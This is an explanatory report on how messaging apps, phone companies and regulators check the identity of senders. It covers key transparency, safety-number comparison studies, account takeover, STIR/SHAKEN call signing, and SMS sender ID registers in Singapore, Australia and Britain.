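A dishonest server that invents a key for the daughter must either put it in the log, where her phone will find it, or show her mother a different log, which the auditors won't sign. Lookups are fast because each step halves the part of the log left to search. According to Yen, finding a key among a billion entries takes at most 30 steps.

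Signal launched its version in August 2026. The app checks the user's own entries automatically, but the user has to tap "Verify automatically" to check a contact. The app requires signatures no more than seven days old from three auditors, run by Cloudflare, Signal itself and the security company Trail of Bits (Trail of Bits, 2026). A malicious server could therefore show people different logs for up to a week before their apps began to warn them. A warning within a week is soon enough to expose long-term spying, but it could come too late to stop a criminal who wants a bill paid today.

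WhatsApp introduced key transparency in 2023, and Cloudflare has audited its log since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*. The auditor sees only hashes, not names or numbers. Messenger added key transparency in November 2025. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that Messenger keeps a separate key for every device someone has logged in on, so it adds hundreds of thousands of keys to its log about every two minutes.

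Apple moved more of the checking onto people's own devices. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* explains that iPhones verify parts of the log and include hashes of it in a small percentage of encrypted messages. If the server has shown two people different logs, their phones can detect it from these hashes. Apple also gives each account a signing key, which signs the keys of all the owner's devices, so a contact who has verified the account key doesn't have to verify it again whenever the owner buys a new phone.

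### How many people check, and how many notice a mismatch

Good figures on how many people compare keys are hard to find, but the available evidence suggests very few do. *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024) reports a German laboratory study in which 15 of 18 people had never checked a contact's safety number in any app. That sample is tiny, and 11 of the 18 had never used Signal. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017) reports a similar impression from 25 students. About half said they were at least moderately aware of end-to-end encryption, but the group seemed to have little experience of comparing codes.

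People who do compare codes often miss a mismatch. In 2015, Shirvanian and Saxena, in *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones*, tested apps that protect calls by having the two people read a few words to each other from their screens. They recruited 128 people online and gave half of them two-word codes and the other half four-word codes. Each participant made a call through a web browser, listened to a speaker for a minute to learn the voice, and then heard that speaker read out codes. Participants were supposed to accept the call only if the words matched those on the screen and the voice was right. Each did this for four speakers, with 64 codes in all.

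| What the participant heard | Accepted, two-word code | Accepted, four-word code |
|---|---|---|
| Right voice, right words | 78% | 75% |
| Right voice, one word wrong | 29–30% | 52% |
| Right voice, every word wrong | 26% | 32% |
| Another person's voice, right words | 40% | 38% |
| Imitated voice, right words | 44% | 39% |

People accepted more wrong codes when the codes were longer, although a four-word code should in theory be far safer than a two-word one. A two-word code should give an attacker a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, but people using one were only about three times as likely to accept a genuine call as a call in which every word was wrong. The researchers made their voice imitations with 2015 software, so the voice results are out of date. Listeners today can barely tell a good clone from the real speaker, which weakens any check that relies on hearing a familiar voice read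 out a code.

Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, tested how well people compare written numbers like those in Signal and WhatsApp. They showed pairs of simulated phone screens to 162 people and asked whether the numbers matched. Each person saw 12 pairs with identical numbers, four that differed in one group of five digits, and four that differed completely.

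| Length of number | Near-matches accepted | Identical pairs rejected | Hashes needed to create a near-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% | 2²⁹ |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% | 2⁶² |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% | 2⁹⁵ |

With the full 60 digits, 31 per cent of participants accepted all four near-matches. But this exaggerates the danger to an ordinary family, because no criminal will do the computation needed to make such a near-match to steal a month's rent. He would have to find a key that gives the same digits as the daughter's in five of the six groups that depend on her key. Each group has 100,000 possible values, so he would need about 10²⁵ attempts. Signal and WhatsApp repeat the hash 5,200 times for each attempt, which brings the total to about 5 × 10²⁸ hashes.

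An attacker without such resources would have a key with quite different digits, and people notice large differences more easily. Even so, of the 184 people who finished the experiment, the researchers excluded 22 (12 per cent) for accepting at least one completely different pair. Some may have just been clicking through a paid task. Scanning a QR code avoids the problem because the phone compares the keys.

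Häring and colleagues tested what people do after the check fails. Their 18 participants played whistleblowers who had to send secret files to three journalists over Signal. Each participant had business cards with details for verifying the journalists, and a red banner in the app led them to the checks. Impostors answered every message, so the only safe choice was to send nothing. Seven people sent files to at least one impostor.

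Four of the seven participants tried to verify the journalists by asking for the safety number in the chat. The impostor read the number off his own screen, and it matched because he was at the other end of that chat. Some of these participants had already seen that the number on the business card was different. One asked why a QR code had failed, and the impostor said he had reinstalled Signal. The study is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows that a convincing explanation can persuade someone to ignore a check that correctly detected an impostor.

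### What to do when a key changes

Most key changes are harmless. Google says a key can change because of a new device, a new SIM card, an expired key or an encryption upgrade, but also because of interception or SIM swapping. According to Meta, WhatsApp handles tens of thousands of new and changed keys a minute, which would come to at least 14.4 million a day.

A notice that a contact's key has changed is therefore weak evidence of fraud until the contact asks for something. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 key change in 10,000 follows an account takeover, and that every criminal asks for money within a day but only 1 in 1,000 honest people with a new phone does. Such a request has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so it raises the chance of fraud from 0.01 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is far too high to send money without a further check.

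After a key-change notice:

1. Don't send money, codes or private information in that chat.
2. Ask the contact, in person or on a call to a number you already had, whether they have a new phone or have reinstalled the app.
3. If they have, compare codes again and mark the contact as verified.
4. If they haven't, stop using the chat and tell them that somebody may have taken over their account.

Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification* gives similar advice. It also tells people who suspect someone has taken over their own account to change their password, sign out of all their devices and remove any they don't recognise.

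### Account takeover

A valid key identifies a device or an account, not the person using it. The Singapore Police Force recorded 587 social media impersonation cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. In 391 of them (66.6 per cent), criminals used compromised WhatsApp accounts to write to the owners' contacts. They asked for an emergency loan, for example, or said they had trouble with a bank transfer, and sometimes asked for more money after the first payment. Victims usually discovered the fraud only when they checked with the account's real owner.

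The 391 cases made up about 2 per cent of all scams reported to the police in that period. Social media impersonation as a whole caused S$3.9 million in losses, including about S$2.1 million from a single case. The other 586 cases averaged roughly S$3,000 each.

Criminals often take over an account by tricking its owner into sharing a registration code. To register a phone number with Signal or WhatsApp, a user has to enter a code sent to that number by text or call. The criminal enters the victim's number, then writes to her posing as a friend or the company's support staff and asks for the code. He may say it went to her by mistake. If she sends it, he can register her account on his own phone. The request often comes from a friend's hijacked account, and the victim's contacts become the next targets.

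Another method exploits the feature that lets people use their account on a computer as well as a phone. The victim scans a QR code or enters a short code, perhaps because a website has told her she must do so to vote in a competition or join a group. This links the criminal's device to her account. Her own phone keeps working, so she may not notice for some time.

| What the criminal does | Key of the daughter's account | What a mother who verified it earlier sees |
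|---|---|---|
| Registers the daughter's number on his own phone | New | A key-change notice, if she has notices turned on |
| Links his device to her account | Unchanged in Signal | Nothing in Signal |
| Picks up her unlocked phone | Unchanged | Nothing |

In Signal, a linked device shares the owner's identity key, so the safety number stays the same. WhatsApp users may have to compare codes again after a contact adds a device, according to Meta. Apple can alert users to an unrecognised device on a contact's account, but only if both people use Contact Key Verification.

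Key transparency cannot detect a criminal who has fully taken over an account, because the log correctly shows everyone the key the account now uses. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* states that the feature "does not prevent impersonation or account compromise". Apple's *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* says the company designed its feature to detect sophisticated attacks on iMessage's servers, not phishing or text scams. These systems protect against a rare attack, while the frauds in Singapore's figures use genuine accounts.

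The account's owner can do more to prevent a takeover than her contacts can. She should never share a registration code, and should check her list of linked devices occasionally. She can also turn on two-step verification, so that a criminal needs a PIN as well as the code. WhatsApp (2023) says only the user can turn on this feature. The PIN doesn't help if she links the criminal's device herself.

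### A message from a new number

The text to "Mum" comes from a number she has never written to, so her phone has no earlier key to compare, and the app accepts the first key it receives. If she taps "Verify automatically" in Signal, she may well see a green tick and the words "Encryption verified", because the criminal owns the number and its key.

If a daughter moves her Signal account to a new number through the app, she keeps her key and her existing chats, so her mother would see the message in their old conversation. A new chat from an unknown number is therefore a reason for suspicion. But if the daughter really has lost her phone, she may have to register again with a new key, and the app then can't distinguish her from an impostor.

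Apple's account key can survive a lost phone, because iCloud Keychain copies it to the owner's other trusted devices. If the mother saved her daughter's public verification code before the phone broke, it should still match when the daughter writes from a new number on the same Apple Account. Both of them must have turned on Contact Key Verification.

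## Checking the number behind a phone call

If the person who wrote "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" calls instead, the mother's phone may show her daughter's name, because a caller can make it appear by forging the daughter's number. An ordinary call carries no key that the phone could compare with an earlier one, as Signal or WhatsApp would, so the mother depends on the phone companies to check the number.

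In the United States, the phone company where a call begins signs the caller's number. Singapore and Britain rely heavily on the blunter method of stopping or altering calls from abroad that show a domestic number.

### Why caller ID can be forged

Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) explains that the data sent with a call include two numbers. Phone companies use the network number to identify where the call came from, and the presentation number appears on the recipient's screen. The two are usually the same, but modern phone systems let callers change the presentation number. Callers can have good reasons to do this. For example, a call centre may work for several businesses, or a company with many offices may want customers to see one main number.

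A criminal can use the same feature to display a number he has no right to. Several companies may carry the call before it reaches the recipient, and the later ones may have no relationship with the caller and no way to check the number.

### How phone companies sign a call

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards for signing the caller's number. US rules require phone companies to use it on the parts of their networks that run on internet technology, with some exemptions. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, describes the process. If a daughter in Ohio calls her mother in Texas:

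1. The daughter's phone company identifies the customer who is calling and considers whether she has the right to use the number.
2. It assigns an attestation level of A, B or C.
3. It puts the number and the attestation level into a small record called a PASSporT, and signs the record with the company's secret key.
4. It attaches the record to the data that set up the call, along with the location of the matching public key.
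5. Any companies along the route pass the record on.
6. The mother's phone company uses the public key to check the signature, and can take the result into account when it decides whether to block or label the call.

| Attestation level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number |
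| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

The key belongs to the phone company, not to the daughter. To sign calls, a company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities and must renew it periodically. This makes it hard for an outsider to pose as a phone company, but doesn't prevent a real company from signing a false claim.

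A phone company that gives a call an A claims to know that the caller has not spoofed the number. A B or C doesn't mean that the number is spoofed. For example, if the daughter calls from an office that gets its numbers from one phone company and makes its calls through another, the second company would normally give her call a B.

Even a correct A rating confirms only the number, not who is calling. A criminal who pretends to be someone's daughter calling from a new number can get an A, because the phone company really did assign him that number. So can a thief who has taken over the daughter's real number or her phone.

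The mother may never see the grade, because phone companies choose whether to send it to the customer's phone. They also feed it into software that estimates whether a call is unwanted. Depending on the company and the phone, she may see a tick, a word such as "Verified", a spam warning or only the number. She could easily mistake a tick for proof of who is calling. In October 2025 the FCC proposed that companies show an A grade only if they also show verified information about the caller's identity.

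### Where the signature gets lost

The signed record has to travel from the daughter's phone company to her mother's, but only internet-based links can carry it, and many companies still use older circuits, known as TDM. One TDM link in the middle of the route removes the signature, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. The next company may sign the call again, but it doesn't know the caller, so it can properly give only a C. The daughter's A could therefore reach her mother's company as a C or not at all. The FCC is also concerned that some companies deliberately send calls over old networks to remove the signature.

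Signatures are missing mostly from calls between smaller companies. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reports that 85 per cent of traffic between the largest US phone companies in 2025 was signed, and that 93 per cent of the signed traffic had an A. Between smaller companies, only 17.5 per cent was signed. TNS (2025) reported that the signed share between smaller companies had fallen by nearly 25 per cent during 2024. TNS attributes the gap to the slow replacement of old circuits. It also sells a service for replacing them, but the FCC agrees that older networks are among the biggest obstacles to STIR/SHAKEN.

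TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, publishes monthly figures on signed calls. In August 2026, 54.8 per cent of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company has seen (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026), up from 38.0 per cent in September 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025).

These figures cover calls that several hundred phone companies, all TransNexus customers, received from other companies. The calls are not a representative sample of American calls, and one with more traffic between the largest companies would probably show a higher share. Grades A, B and C together account for 47.5 per cent of calls, and TransNexus does not explain the remaining 7.3 percentage points of signed calls.

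### What an A grade is worth

TransNexus also estimates how many calls with each grade are robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. The likelihood ratios in the table, calculated from TransNexus's August figures, compare robocalls with all other calls.

| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
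| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 2.6 |
| All calls | 100% | 3.2% | 1 |

An A grade halves the odds that a call is a robocall, and a C grade multiplies them by about two and a half. If the overall figure of 3.2 per cent includes unsigned calls, about 3.5 per cent of the calls without a reported grade were robocalls, so a missing grade is almost no evidence either way.

Suppose that half of all urgent calls asking for money are fraudulent, and that the grades distinguish fraudulent calls from honest ones as well as they distinguish robocalls from other calls. A C grade would then raise the chance of fraud from 50 to about 72 per cent. An A grade would lower it to about 33 per cent, which is still too high for a parent to send money.

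#### Companies that sign many robocalls

TransNexus ranks companies by the share of robocalls among the calls they sign. In August 2026, the ten companies with the highest shares gave the top grade, A, to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. Across the industry, A also made up 71 per cent of calls with a reported grade (33.8 out of 47.5).

Their grades also change quickly. In September 2025 the ten worst companies gave an A to 89.4 per cent of the calls they signed. By November they were giving fewer As and more Bs, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025). The share with an A was back up to 87.7 per cent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026). The ten companies may not be the same each month, which could explain some of the change. It seems unlikely that so many callers lost the right to their numbers in the autumn and regained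 it by January.

Knowing which company signed a call may therefore be more informative than knowing the call's grade. TransNexus recommends that phone companies consider the signer's reputation. ZipDX, another company in the industry, told the FCC that 25 phone companies accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had analysed.

#### Robocalls and impersonation

The robocall figures are only a rough guide to impersonation. Many robocalls are honest, such as reminders of dentist's appointments, and a firm that makes unwanted sales calls may show its real number. But a criminal who phones one mother and talks to her in her daughter's cloned voice isn't making a robocall in the usual sense, and software that detects mass calling would probably miss him.

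An analysis by the American Bankers Association, which the FCC cites, comes closer to measuring impersonation. It covered 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls had an A or B, compared with 39.5 per cent of all calls in TransNexus's August data. The two sets of calls come from different sources and probably different periods, so they don't give a reliable likelihood ratio, but they provide no evidence that good grades are rarer among spoofed calls. The analysis also combines A with B, although an A on a spoofed call is always wrong and a B can be correct, because a company that gives a B doesn't claim to have verified the number.

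TNS reported a cleaner test to the FCC, using calls that showed invalid numbers. None of these calls should get an A, because no customer can have the right to use an invalid number. In the first half of 2025, certain large companies gave an A to about 8 per cent of them, and smaller companies gave an A to 57 per cent.

#### Why companies give the wrong grade

In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer had a right to use the numbers.

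The existing standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a right to use a number. The FCC blames wrong grades partly on this vagueness and partly on dishonest companies. Resellers are another problem because a company may sell calling services to a reseller, which sells them to other resellers or to the public. The company that signs the call then knows the first reseller but may know nothing about the caller.

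Criminals can also use SIM boxes, devices that put calls onto a mobile network through ordinary SIM cards. TNS warns that these fraudulent calls can get an A rating because they start inside a trusted company's network.

### The US proposals of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three attestation levels into its own rules and to specify what evidence a company needs for each. The main changes would be:

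- A company could verify a customer's right to a number by having assigned the number itself. If another phone company had assigned it, a calling company that acts as the customer could present a "delegate certificate" from the assigning company.
- A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, as in the Lingo case, would not be enough for an A.
- Companies could not deliberately give a grade that was too high or too low, or make a better grade depend on buying another product.
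- A company that serves callers directly, including a reseller, would have to decide the grades for their calls.
- Companies could no longer accept unsigned calls over internet-based links.

The FCC also wants stricter policing of the companies that sign calls. The Governance Authority, which oversees STIR/SHAKEN, can withdraw a company's permission to obtain certificates. It has done so in response to FCC enforcement, but it told FCC staff that the only companies it had permanently removed on its own initiative were ones that failed to pay fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. The FCC proposed that the authority collect evidence from call-screening companies and the industry group that traces illegal calls, and act on it without waiting for a formal complaint.

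If companies followed these rules, an A would be much better evidence that the number was genuine, though not of who was using it.

A related FCC proposal would require phone companies to collect at least the name, physical address, government identification number and an alternative phone number of every new or renewing customer. This could make it harder for scammers to buy a number anonymously, but it would also make it harder for everyone else. Sixteen groups have objected that the plan would undermine privacy, according to Techdirt's *shaken/stir*.

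The FCC's decisions in November 2026 concerned access to phone numbers rather than attestation. Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* that the FCC voted on 19 November to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet calling companies, including those that already have permission, will also need new national security certifications before they can obtain numbers directly.

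### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

A call that arrives from abroad but shows a domestic landline number is suspicious, because a landline is fixed to one place. The company that brings the call into the country can block it without a signature or knowing who is calling. Mobile numbers are harder, since a daughter on holiday may be calling home from her own phone.

Singapore's phone companies have blocked foreign calls that spoof local landline or mobile numbers since December 2022. Since 2017, they had been verifying callers within Singapore before connecting their calls. IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator, counted about 700 million calls from abroad showing Singapore numbers in the first nine months of 2022, and 18 million in the same months of 2023. The companies judged 12 million of the 18 million to be spoofed and blocked them.

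Blocking those 12 million calls accounts for only a small part of the drop of 682 million. Most of the drop came from callers making fewer calls, which supports IMDA's view that the measure deterred criminals from spoofing local numbers. But some criminals probably kept calling and showed foreign numbers instead. Phone companies blocked more than 300 million calls from international numbers of all kinds in the first nine months of 2023, twice as many as a year earlier, although better detection may explain part of that increase.

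#### Phone scams in Singapore

Scams that begin with a phone call have since become much less common in Singapore, according to the Singapore Police Force. Its figures include "fake friend" calls, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim knows.

| Reported cases | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams that began with a phone call | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49% |
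| Fake friend calls | 1,052 | 353 | −66% |
| Social media impersonation | 397 | 587 | +48% |
| All scams | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14% |

Blocking spoofed numbers cannot by itself explain these falls, because Singapore was already doing it throughout both periods. Singapore introduced several other measures between the two. Courts could sentence scammers to caning from 30 December 2025, and from February 2026 nobody could hold more than ten postpaid SIM cards. Police shut down more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026 and took part in operations against scammers abroad. Major banks also began to confirm their calls to customers through notices in their apps. Singapore introduced these measures nationwide. Starting them in only some districts might have let researchers measure their separate effects.

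Some criminals may also have switched methods. Cases of social media impersonation, most of which involve hijacked WhatsApp accounts, rose by 190 while fake friend calls fell by 699. Even if every additional case came from a criminal who had given up phone calls, this would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

#### Britain and Poland

British phone companies block most calls from abroad that show a UK landline number, under Ofcom guidance that took effect in January 2025. BT had adopted the measures voluntarily before then, and Ofcom says it stopped up to a million calls a day from entering its network in the first month. Phone companies also block calls that show a number on Ofcom's Do Not Originate list. Banks and public bodies use these numbers only to receive calls, so any call that appears to come from one must be fake.

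The landline rule left a gap for UK mobile numbers, which begin with +447 when dialled from abroad. Some phone companies told Ofcom that criminals may have switched to spoofing these. In early 2026 Ofcom asked the mobile networks how many calls arrived from abroad showing such numbers. The total was about six times the number of calls the networks knew to be genuine, with estimates for individual networks ranging from about four to thirteen times. If all the others were spoofed, five out of every six calls would be fake, but the true share is likely to be lower because some businesses legitimately use "virtual" mobile numbers whose calls start in a foreign data centre.

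Whether a network can check a roaming customer's call depends on the technology. When a daughter abroad calls home to Britain over 4G or 5G, the call normally goes through her own British network, which can confirm the number. Over 2G or 3G, it may go through other companies that have no contact with her network. The company that brings the call into Britain then can't tell it from one made by a criminal spoofing her number.

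Ofcom decided on 15 July 2026 that companies should hide the number on such a call unless the route verifies it. The guidance takes effect on 15 July 2027, though Ofcom encourages companies to act sooner. It also considered expecting mobile networks to send all roaming calls through the caller's home network where possible, but concluded that this would add cost without adding protection.

Hiding the number lets through a criminal's call as well as a real one from a daughter. The consumer group Which? argued that the plan would leave gaps for fraudsters, and that Ofcom's own data suggested about 20 per cent of consumers would not be protected. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24 per cent of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar UK mobile number, compared with 17 per cent for a withheld number and 8 per cent for an unfamiliar foreign country code. Hiding the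 number may therefore make only a modest difference to whether people answer calls from strangers.

The benefit should be greater for calls that spoof a relative's number. Without a number to match, the mother's phone cannot show her daughter's name, so a criminal abroad loses the most convincing part of the deception. But when the daughter is travelling, her real calls may also arrive without a name. Ofcom warns that calls from withheld numbers can be legitimate and important.

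Poland chose a more precise check. When a call from abroad shows a Polish mobile number, an automatic query to the number's own network checks whether that customer is roaming. If the daughter's phone is at home in Warsaw, a foreign call from her number must be false. If she is abroad, however, a spoofed call could pass a check that covers only roaming. Oman and Saudi Arabia have similar systems. Ofcom thinks such a check would be difficult to introduce in Britain because companies would first have to agree on a common method and a trusted service to run it, and because there is less complete information about which companies bring calls into the country.

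None of these measures catches a criminal inside the country who uses a real number. Ofcom (2026) opened investigations in September into Vonage Business and Voxbone over concerns that scammers were misusing numbers the two companies held. In November the Home Office (2026) announced that the government and mobile networks had blocked more than a billion scam calls and messages in a year. It also reported more than 15,000 cases in 2026 of fraudsters posing as mobile phone companies, up 85 per cent. Some of those frauds may have started online or by text, but the number of blocked calls is still a poor measure of how much fraud remains.

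## Checking the sender name on a text or email

A text can show a name, called a sender ID, such as "AusPost" where the sender's phone number would normally be. Criminals can forge the sender ID of a bank or courier, so they don't have to explain an unfamiliar number as they do in a text like "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" Email has a similar weakness because the sender fills in the "From" line.

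### Why a text can carry any name

Every SMS has a field for the sender's address, which can hold either a phone number or up to 11 characters of text. Companies usually send texts over the internet to a messaging provider, which passes them to the phone networks. The company chooses a name, and the provider puts it in the field. The SMS system itself doesn't verify who owns a name, so a provider that doesn't check its customers may let a criminal send texts as "AusPost".

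The recipient's phone groups texts into conversations by sender name. If a real text and a forged one both show "AusPost" and no phone number, the phone puts them in the same thread. iiNet, an Australian internet provider, warns customers about this on its help page *Text messages*. Someone who receives a fake demand for a delivery fee and scrolls up to check the sender may find genuine notices about parcels that arrived. They can't test the sender by replying either, because texts with a sender ID are one-way, according to Aussie Broadband's *What you need to know about the SMS Sender ID Register*.

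### How a register works

A sender ID register lists the names that organisations may use. ACMA's *Explanatory Statement Telecommunications (SMS Sender ID Register) Industry Standard 2025* (2025), published by the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the country's telecoms regulator, describes the process in detail. For an organisation with an Australian business number, the usual steps are:

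1. The organisation asks its messaging provider to register a name.
2. The provider checks that the name matches the organisation's business name, company name, trade mark or web domain. An abbreviation or set of initials counts as a match.
3. ACMA's system looks up the organisation in the national business register, checks the applicant's identity and confirms that the applicant may act for the organisation.
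4. Before the provider lets a customer use the name, it confirms that the name is registered to that customer and that the customer has authorised both the provider and the person making the request.
5. The phone company that delivers each text looks up the name in a copy of the register no more than 24 hours old. If the name isn't there, the company replaces it with "Unverified".

Phone companies must block texts that show a sender name if they come from an Australian provider that has not joined the scheme, even if the name is registered. Texts from foreign providers lose their sender names unless they arrive through an approved Australian partner. This stops a criminal abroad from copying a registered name.

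The system relies heavily on the provider that first accepts the text. At step 5, the delivering company has to check only that "AusPost" is a registered name, not that Australia Post sent the text. Companies that carry the text in between don't have to check the name. If a provider skips step 4, or a criminal breaks into a customer's messaging account, a forged text can arrive under a registered name. STIR/SHAKEN has a similar weakness because it depends on the first phone company to grade a call honestly.

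ACMA tries to limit the damage by tracing scams back to their source. A company that finds a scam text using a registered sender name must report it within two business days, and the companies along its route must identify the provider that sent it. ACMA can then remove the name or the provider from the register.

Several organisations can also use the same registered name if each has a valid claim to it, according to ACMA's *Sending text messages with your business or organisation name*. This is likely with initials. The rules forbid misleading names and allow only basic Latin letters, digits and symbols, so a criminal can't register a copy of a bank's name that uses a lookalike Cyrillic letter.

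### Singapore's results

Singapore began a pilot in August 2021 and launched a voluntary register of sender names in March 2022. Phone companies blocked texts that used a registered name without permission, but a criminal could still use the name of an organisation that hadn't joined, or an invented name. IMDA (2022) acknowledged this gap and proposed compulsory registration.

Since 31 January 2023, texts with unregistered sender names have appeared under the label "Likely-SCAM". The number of registered merchants rose from 198 in October 2022, when IMDA announced the compulsory scheme, to nearly 4,000 in December 2023.

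IMDA reports two large falls in SMS scams:

| Scheme | Period | Fall in SMS scam cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Last quarter of 2021 to second quarter of 2022 | 64% |
| Compulsory | Three months after 31 January 2023 | 70% |

The first figure probably overstates the effect of the register. IMDA had brought the launch forward because of a surge in SMS scams, so the comparison starts from an unusually bad period, and cases might have fallen anyway. According to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023), texts accounted for 10 per cent of scam reports in 2021 as a whole and about 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2022. If the share had also been 10 per cent in the last quarter of 2021, a 64 per cent fall in SMS scams would mean that all scam reports had dropped by 55 per cent in six months. More likely, texts made up a much larger share than usual at the end of 2021.

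Other measures also affected both figures. Phone companies had blocked known scam texts and links since 2019, and in 2022 they began scanning texts within their networks for signs of fraud. IMDA credits the register with the 70 per cent fall, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the register's effect from the effect of scanning. Three months is also too short a period to show whether the fall lasted.

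The figures show that SMS scams became much rarer while the register was expanding. The register could plausibly have contributed, because it removed a method that criminals had been using. The growth to nearly 4,000 merchants measures only how many organisations joined.

Singapore's government agencies now send almost all their texts under one protected name, "gov.sg". They have sent 360 million, and the Singapore Police Force reports that no scam text has ever come from that sender ID. But in the first half of 2026, police recorded 1,363 cases of criminals impersonating government officials, with losses of S$90.8 million. Most of these criminals used phone calls or WhatsApp, which the protected text sender name doesn't cover.

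### Australia's register

Australia's compulsory register of sender names went live on 1 July 2026. ACMA (2026) reported that 2,761 organisations had registered 3,648 names by the end of March, and the total had passed 17,000 by June, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026).

Companies that break the rules face court penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach. ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* explains that, for now, phone companies relabel texts from unregistered sender names as "Unverified" instead of blocking them, to give honest organisations time to register. Phones group texts by sender name, so all "Unverified" texts end up in one thread, where a dentist's reminder may appear alongside scams.

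ACMA had planned to use the label "Likely SCAM", but changed it to "Unverified" after consulting the industry and the public. The milder wording suits a new register because the label also appears on texts from honest senders who haven't registered. As more of them join, the label becomes a more useful warning. Suppose, for example, that 1 in 1,000 texts with a sender ID is a forgery, that phone companies relabel every forgery, and that 5 per cent of honest texts come from unregistered organisations. Among 100,000 texts, 100 forgeries and 4,995 honest texts would carry the label, so only about 2 per cent of the labelled texts would be scams. If nearly everyone registered and only 0.1 per cent of honest texts carried the label, about half of the labelled texts would be scams.

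#### Honest senders with the wrong label

Some organisations that had registered still lost their sender names at the launch. On 1 July, the booking service bookitLive (2026) told customers that their texts were appearing as "Unverified" despite successful registration. IsDown, a website that tracks outages, recorded a similar fault at the messaging provider MessageMedia that affected some customers for about seven hours (*Australia*, 2026). Twilio, another provider, announced on 2 July that it had fixed a fault that mistakenly overwrote registered names (*Issue With Some Verified Senders Appearing as Unverified*, 2026).

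These faults seem to have been brief, but organisations that haven't registered keep the label until they do. According to *Australia*, a guide from the messaging company Sinch, some find out only when their customers tell them, and registration then takes three to five business days. ACMA (2026) warned before the launch that customers might ignore or delete such texts. Someone could miss a medical appointment as a result, so false alarms can do harm even if nobody loses money to fraud.

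#### Evidence so far

There appear to be no published figures yet on how the register has affected fraud. Messaging and phone companies must tell ACMA every quarter how many texts they relabelled, but that number will include both forgeries and texts from honest organisations that haven't registered.

Australians lost nearly A$18 million to SMS scams in 2025, up from just over A$14 million in reported losses in 2024. A fall in losses after July 2026 wouldn't prove that the register was responsible, because phone companies were already blocking scam texts. They blocked more than 45 million in the first three months of 2026.

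Ireland began marking texts from unregistered names "Likely Scam" in July 2025. Hong Kong instead puts a # in front of registered names. This avoids casting suspicion on honest organisations that haven't registered, but recipients have to notice when the # is missing.

### Texts outside the register

None of these registers would affect the text to "Mum", because it comes from an ordinary mobile number. ACMA's *Getting text messages from businesses and organisations* states that the Australian rules don't cover texts from phone numbers or messages in WhatsApp, iMessage and Facebook Messenger.

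Criminals posing as companies can text from ordinary numbers, but so do many honest organisations, so the lack of a sender name doesn't prove a text is fake. HotDoc's *Stronger SMS scam protection for your patients with Registered Sender ID* explains that the medical booking service still sends appointment reminders from a mobile number so that patients can reply to confirm or cancel. Patients should be suspicious, though, if an organisation that has always used a registered name suddenly texts from a number.

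Criminals can also bypass the phone companies with an SMS blaster, a portable device that imitates a mobile mast. Nearby phones connect to it and receive texts under any name the criminal chooses. These texts never pass through the real network, so no phone company can check the name against the register. Given these gaps, ACMA's claim that the public can trust any text with a sender ID is too strong.

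### Whether the fraud moves elsewhere

When a register makes one method harder, criminals may switch to another, which criminologists call displacement. If displacement were complete, a register would reduce SMS scams without reducing total fraud.

Scammers switching from SMS to other channels can explain only a small part of the early rise in Singapore's scams. Police recorded 13,576 scams in the first half of 2022 and 22,853 in the first half of 2023, a rise of 68 per cent, while registration became compulsory and SMS scams fell sharply. If about 8 per cent of the scams in early 2022 began with a text, as in the second quarter, there were roughly 1,100 of them. Even if every one had moved to another channel, they would account for only about 12 per cent of the 9,277 additional cases.

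More recent figures show how the first contact between criminals and victims has changed:

| First contact in Singapore | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging platforms | 4,731 | 4,636 | −2% |
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −24% |
| Online shopping platforms | 1,857 | 1,890 | +2% |
| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49% |
| All other methods | 3,967 | 4,176 | +5% |

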